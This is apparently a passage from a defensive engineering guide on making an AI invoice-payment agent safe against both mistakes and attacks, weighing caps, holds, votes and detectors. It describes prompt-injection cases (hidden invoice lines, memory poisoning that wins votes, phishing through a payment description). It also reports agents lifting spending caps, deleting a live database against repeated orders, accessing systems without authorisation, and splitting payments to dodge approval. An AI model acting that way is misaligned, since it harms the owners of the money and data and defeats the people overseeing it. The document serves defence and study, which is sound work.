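| Fewer permissions | Limits what a mistaken agent can damage | Limits what a thief can make the agent do | People have to do some tasks themselves |
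| Spending cap | Limits the loss | Limits the loss, unless the thief can split a payment | Large payments wait |
| Delay or backup | Leaves time to undo a mistake | Same, unless the thief can also reach the backup | Slower payments |
| Phone call about new bank details | Catches misread digits | Catches a thief's account, if the phone number comes from the vendor record | Clerks' time |
| Automatic retry | Overcomes short outages | Little help, and may give the attacker another chance | Possible duplicate payments |
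| Majority vote of several models | Outvotes an occasional misreading | Weak if every model reads the same hidden line | More computing |
| Injection detector | Little help | Blocks many familiar attacks | Blocks some honest invoices |

### Limits that hold whatever the cause

According to *APort Vault* (2026), a test of payment agents, the model can stop a fraudulent transfer by declining to request it, or software between the model and the payment tool can block it. The software can do this whether the request results from an accidental fault or an attack, for example by holding a payment to an account missing from the vendor record. Gutfraind and Bier similarly observe that many of the best defences against adversaries are ordinary good engineering, such as barriers between users and sensitive data.

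A spending cap works only if the agent can't change it. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that nine of ten leading models bypassed user-set policies to lift spending caps in tests at Cornell Tech and Yale. The invoice company should enforce its $10,000 limit in the payment software. It also needs a limit on the total, because a thief could still take $300,000 with 30 forgeries. If the software sends no more than $20,000 a day in total to accounts added in the past month, the company can lose at most $20,000 a day through newly added wrong accounts, whether a clerk mistyped the account number or a thief supplied it.

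Many mistakes do little harm if they can be undone. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes how Claude, Anthropic's AI model, deleted a year of lecture notes while updating page numbers. Dropbox still had copies, so the loss was temporary.

Payments are harder to reverse. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) points out that once a payment has settled on a blockchain, correcting the agent's answer doesn't bring the money back. When simulated sellers asked agents to pay again for data they had already bought, the agents did so in 52 of 108 encounters. The invoice company could have its software reject a second payment for the same invoice and hold the first payment to any new account for two days. Syed and colleagues put managing financial accounts in their second-highest risk tier, which covers significant but recoverable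 harm. That seems right for a payment to an honest stranger, but a thief may empty the account within hours, so the loss may be recoverable only while the payment is on hold.

Human confirmation is less reliable than many designers assume. RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома* reports that the security company Cyera studied 344 incidents with AI agents at companies and estimated that mandatory human confirmation of irreversible actions would have prevented most of them. That estimate depends on people refusing dangerous requests.

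Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers supervised a coding agent, and the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while Anthropic's automatic classifier caught 89%. @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由* adds that the share the testers caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

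Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects. The classifier may also do much worse in other tests. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes a different test second-hand, and its figures imply that the classifier missed 115 of 142 actions it should have blocked.

A phone call to a supplier has an advantage over a permission request because the clerk learns something that neither the invoice nor the agent could provide. The company should still keep the calls rare enough that clerks take each one seriously.

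### Retries and votes

Retries helped agents get past temporary rate limits in Gupta's experiments, but they can also help a thief. Suppose the agent obeys a hidden line in 30% of runs, and the software processes a failed invoice up to three times. If the runs are independent, the probability that the agent obeys at least once is:

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

The company should therefore retry only the step that failed, such as the e-mail search, rather than have the model read the whole invoice again.

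Majority voting can work well against accidental faults. In *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), models were asked for the hazard codes of chemical substances, and a vote masked 36 of the 37 failures by a single model. The test included only seven substances, so it is weak evidence that the models fail independently.

Shared failures limit how much adding votes can reduce errors. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives an example in which a model gets 5.5% of ledger transactions wrong and the correlation between any two attempts is 0.12. If that correlation comes from occasional problems that defeat every attempt at once, the error rate can't fall below about 0.055 × 0.12, or 0.7%, however many attempts are included in the vote.

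An attacker can also exploit the way a vote counts answers. *SMSR* (2026) examines attacks that plant a false statement in an agent's memory. The system answered a question several times and chose the most common wording. The misled runs gave almost identical answers, such as "The limit is $50,000", while the others expressed uncertainty in many different ways. The false answer could therefore win even if only a minority of runs gave it. In one small experiment, the attack succeeded 93.3% of the time when the system counted wordings and 13.3% when it first grouped answers by meaning.

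Account numbers cannot be paraphrased, but several models may still follow the same hidden instruction. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports preliminary experiments in which committees of models from one family gave much less protection against injection than mixed committees. For a new account number, the invoice company could require all the models to agree, instead of a majority, so that the payment is held if even one model does not follow the instruction. If three models each misread 1% of account numbers independently, this rule would hold about 3% of legitimate account changes, which the clerks could manage.

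### What attack defences cost in completed work

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated results for several defences of an agent built on a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. An injection detector, which looks for text that appears to give the agent orders, kept attack success low but greatly reduced the number of legitimate tasks the agent completed. A filter that chose the agent's tools from the task description, before the agent read any outside text, did slightly better against attacks with no apparent drop in completed tasks.

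That filter wouldn't help the invoice agent much, because every task requires the payment tool. The company needs to limit what the agent can do with the tool. Progent enforces such limits by checking each tool call and its values against written rules. *NOMOS* (2026) tested it on banking tasks. *CapLite* (2026) proposes a stricter defence for small language models. The defence accepts certain values, such as a record's identifier, only if the user's request states them.

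| Defence | Attack success | Honest work |
|---|---|---|
| Injection detector, GPT-4o | 7.9% | Completed tasks fell from 67.1% to 42.1% |
| Tool filter, same agent | 6.5% | 69.7% completed, against 67.1% without it |
| Progent, banking tasks | Fell from 46.5% to 5.6% | Completed tasks fell by 16.7 percentage points |
| CapLite, 15 small models | None in 13,935 runs | Tasks completed during attacks fell from 50.2% to 29.0% |

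Between 8% and 12% of CapLite's failures occurred because it asked for confirmation of a value that appeared only in a tool's output. A new account number on an invoice is such a value. The invoice company wants someone to confirm new account numbers, so the company might count many of those failures as successes.

Progent's good result doesn't carry over to every agent. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent's rules to coding agents that write free-form operating-system commands. The rules gave no clear protection, and they reduced useful work by 64% to 75% on three of the four models for which this was measured. Rules are much easier to write for a payment order, which has only a few fields, such as the supplier, account and amount. Wang and colleagues also warn that some defences refuse requests so early that the agent becomes unusable for complex tasks, while others can triple the cost of running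 it.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) used a simulation to compare detectors with rules enforced outside the model. A detector combined with markers around outside text cut the success rate of single attacks from 62.8% to 6.6%. When an attacker had up to 25 attempts, every attack succeeded with or without these defences. This result partly reflects the simulation's assumption that such defences weaken with each attempt. With the strongest enforced rules, the worst action averaged 0.23 on a harm scale from 0 to 10, compared with 6.69 without a defence.

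Adding the detector to that policy reduced single-attempt attacks further but also blocked 4.5% of honest tasks. If the invoice company had to process the same share of its 100,000 honest invoices by hand, at five minutes each, clerks would spend 375 hours a year on them. At $30 an hour, that would cost $11,250, more than twice the estimated theft loss of $5,000. The company should install the software check first and add a detector only if it blocks far fewer honest invoices in tests.

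### When one safeguard weakens another

A fail-safe design puts a system into a safe state when something goes wrong. Gutfraind and Bier recommend it for systems built on language models, which could, for example, hand control to a person. But an attacker who can cause the fault can force the system into that state as often as they like.

Approvals can create a similar problem. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes a user, Alice, whose approval of an e-mail reply permits the agent's next message, whatever it contains. If a hidden instruction makes the agent send her private data first, that message uses up the approval, and the software then blocks her real reply. If she approves the exact text, the private data can't replace it, though an attacker who can time the messages may still learn whether the data match the reply. The invoice company's clerks should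 likewise approve a specific amount, account and invoice number instead of "the next payment".

Dongol also analyses a "fence", which withdraws tools as soon as the agent reads untrusted text. If the fence covers every tool that an injected instruction could call and never restores them, it provably prevents that instruction from adding a leak, under stated assumptions including that each injection makes only one tool call. The proof covers data leaks but not payments that an attacker triggers. A fence that blocked everything would also meet this guarantee, so Dongol says that engineers must test separately whether the agent can still finish its work. The invoice agent has to pay after reading an invoice, but the company could still withdraw the agent's ability to send e-mails or open other suppliers' records.

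More detailed logs make failures easier to trace, but they also create another place from which suppliers' bank details could be stolen. The stronger attackers Dongol describes can learn from refused requests that appear in a log or error message, and Wang and colleagues note that attackers have hidden instructions in log files. The company could keep the original invoices in a restricted archive and show only the last four digits of account numbers in everyday logs. If it uses a language model to summarise the logs, that model should have no access to payments.

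### Settling the fail-safe stop

Engineers have no general formula for resolving such conflicts. *D4.3 Safety-Security Co-Engineering Framework* (2022), from the robotics research project SESAME, cites a review by Lyu and colleagues that lists this as a gap in the field. The people who understand each risk therefore have to settle the conflict together.

Suppose the invoice company has made its payment software hold every order while the checker is down, so a thief's flood of documents now stops all payments. The company receives about 400 invoices per working day. Confirming a day's invoices by phone, at five minutes a call, would take clerks 33 hours. A thief could also exploit the backlog by posing as an unpaid supplier and pressing a clerk to skip the usual checks.

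The accounts manager wants to keep the stop because the agent sometimes mixes up suppliers, but the security tester wants to remove it because an outsider can trigger it. They agree on a narrower rule. During an outage, the software will release only orders under $2,000 that go to an account that has been in the supplier's record for at least 90 days. Suppose 340 of the day's 400 orders qualify. The other 60 require five hours of phone calls, which one clerk can manage.

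The rule leaves some risk. The agent might identify the wrong supplier, and the order would then match that supplier's record. At ten mix-ups a year, the company would expect 10 / 250 = 0.04 mix-ups on a working day without the checker. Even if each cost the full $2,000, the expected loss would be $80 a day. A thief who causes an outage gains little unless they changed the vendor record at least 90 days earlier.

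The tester also proposes limiting document size. The accounts manager tries the limit on last year's invoices and finds one building firm that regularly sends 200 pages, so they give that firm a higher limit. The tester then floods a test copy of the system to confirm that small payments continue. They record the rule, the test results, the remaining risk and the name of the director who accepted it.

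### One safety case, two branches

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The invoice company's top claim could be that expected losses from payments to wrong accounts stay within the limits its directors have set, if the company receives at most 40 malicious invoices a year. The claim has to include this condition because nobody has measured the attack rate.

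The accident and attack arguments can share this claim, the description of the system, the list of hazards and the safeguards that work against both accidents and attacks. SESAME's framework supports this because, like Grechi and colleagues' data format, it treats an attack as a kind of failure. It also estimates the risk of attacks and accidental failures in the same way, which the invoice company shouldn't do without reliable attack rates.

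Below the top claim, the accident branch is the argument that wrong payments on honest invoices are rare enough. Its evidence could include the trial of 3,000 different invoices, with the mix of bad scans and the 0.1% upper limit. The attack branch is the argument that a thief with stated abilities could take only a limited amount. Its evidence is the tester's attempts to defeat the agent, and the software checks and spending caps that would apply even if the language model followed every instruction.

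A shared safeguard appears once in the system description but needs evidence in both branches. For the phone call, the accident branch could include how often clerks catch a misread digit. The attack branch should include whether the tester managed to change a supplier's phone number in the vendor record or persuade a clerk to call a different one. The case also needs a claim about combined faults and attacks, supported by tests in which a forged invoice arrives during an outage.

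Some changes make the evidence in only one branch out of date, while others affect both:

| Change | Accident branch | Attack branch |
|---|---|---|
| New version of either language model | Reopen: it may read digits differently | Reopen: it may respond differently to hidden text |
| New tool or permission | Reopen: mistakes may do more damage | Reopen: a thief may have more to misuse |
| Higher payment limit | Recalculate the losses | Reopen: more thieves may try |
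| Suppliers start sending phone photos of invoices | Reopen: the mix of faulty inputs has changed | Reopen if photos offer a new way to hide text |
| Researchers publish a new injection method | Leave closed unless the repair affects honest invoices | Reopen |
| More misreadings than the tests predicted | Reopen | Check whether somebody is causing them |

A repair in one branch can also create work in the other. If the tester adds a filter after learning of a new attack, the accounts manager has to check how many honest invoices it blocks. Syed and colleagues propose a similar process for an agent's whole life, with expected evidence and a decision about whether to proceed at each stage. They say nobody has validated their framework empirically. The invoice company can start more modestly by rerunning its paired test of misprints and forgeries before it accepts any new model.

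### Incidents with and without an attacker

Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a prompt-injection flaw that their security company found in a bank's assistant. In their demonstration, an attacker sent a customer €0.02 with instructions in the payment description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and could deliver a convincing phishing message. One working demonstration is enough to show that the weakness existed, even though the company sells protection for AI agents and so has a reason to publicise the danger.

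Salt Labs found a flaw in Manus, an AI agent that can read its owner's e-mail. According to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, the researchers e-mailed it disguised code, which Manus decoded and ran before warning the owner. The flaw has since been fixed, but the case shows why an assessor should test whether a detector acts before the tool runs.

In 2025, an agent from the coding service Replit deleted a live database with no attacker involved. According to @IT, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software conference SaaStr, had told the agent 11 times not to change anything. The agent concluded that recreating the tables was the "cleanest" repair and destroyed more than 1,200 records. @IT attributes this to the agent's bad judgment in using the permissions it had, not to malice.

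The bank's assistant and the Replit agent had a similar weakness: both relied on a language model to treat text correctly. Limits outside the model could have reduced the harm in either case. The bank could stop its assistant from showing links from payment descriptions, and a coding service can deny its agent access to live data. But the follow-up tests should differ. The bank's testers need to keep inventing new instructions, while the coding service needs to find out which ordinary repair tasks lead its agent to delete things.

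Damage without an attacker is common enough to test for separately. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 such cases, and RIAMO reports that deleted data accounted for 65 of the 137 cases in which Cyera recorded actual damage. These are counts of public reports, so they don't show how often agents fail in use.

The 2026 incidents at AI laboratories fit neither the category of accidental faults nor that of deliberate attacks. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic acknowledged that their models had accessed real systems without authorisation during research or security tests. OpenAI attributed its largest incident to misaligned behaviour, meaning its agents pursued their task in ways nobody intended, while the other companies blamed misconfigured test environments. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers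 were investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

An agent that works around a restriction acts like an attacker, but no outsider has directed it. The company therefore needs a third label for causes, such as "unauthorised agent conduct". This label would cover an invoice agent that splits a $15,000 payment to avoid human approval. Rates from honest invoices may not predict such conduct, and an injection detector won't find it because there is no injected text. Gutfraind and Bier advise engineers to consider language models themselves as potential adversaries, which means testing whether permissions and caps still hold when the agent tries to get around them.

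### Recording an incident before its cause is known

Investigators often know what happened long before they know why. In 2026, a Swedish television production lost the finished edit of an entire season. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that newspaper sources blamed an AI agent with access to the server. The broadcaster blamed human factors and a failed backup, though its programme director didn't entirely rule out AI involvement. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* adds that the broadcaster has kept the details of its investigation private. An assessor could still record that the edit was lost, the raw footage survived and the backup failed, and that the backup needs repair regardless of who deleted the files.

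Sometimes it is also unclear who is responsible. Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* reports that the research lab Transluce found that AI agents had tried to break into a Canadian government website. Transluce didn't confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, although the tactics resembled those of agents it had previously linked to the company.

Boston and colleagues sort an agent's failures by the severity of their effects before investigators look for root causes. The invoice company can do the same. If a supplier reports that an $8,400 payment never arrived, the first entry in the incident record should give the amount, the account that received it, the time and the safeguards that were running. The company should also preserve the vendor record as it stood that day, the model versions, the prompts, the tool calls and the original invoice, because the extracted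 text alone might not reveal a smudge or a line of white text.

The cause should stay marked "unknown" while the accounts manager and the tester check each possibility against the evidence. Meanwhile, the company should act as if a thief were responsible, because a thief may use the same method again tomorrow. It could hold all payments to the receiving account and search recent invoices for similar text.

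The uncertain cause also affects the company's estimates. Suppose this is the only wrong payment in a year. If it was an accident, the 95% upper limit on the accident rate is about 4.7 a year. If it was a theft, the company has seen no accidents, and the limit is about three a year. The company should report both figures until it identifies the cause, and count the $8,400 only once in its total losses.

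Public incident reports often lack the information needed to settle such questions. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a collection of 59 incidents that the security company Manifold compiled. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version. The median delay before disclosure was 70 days. If the invoice company revises its safety case using a report that omits the cause, it should reopen both branches, starting with any safeguard that its own agent shares with the agent that failed.
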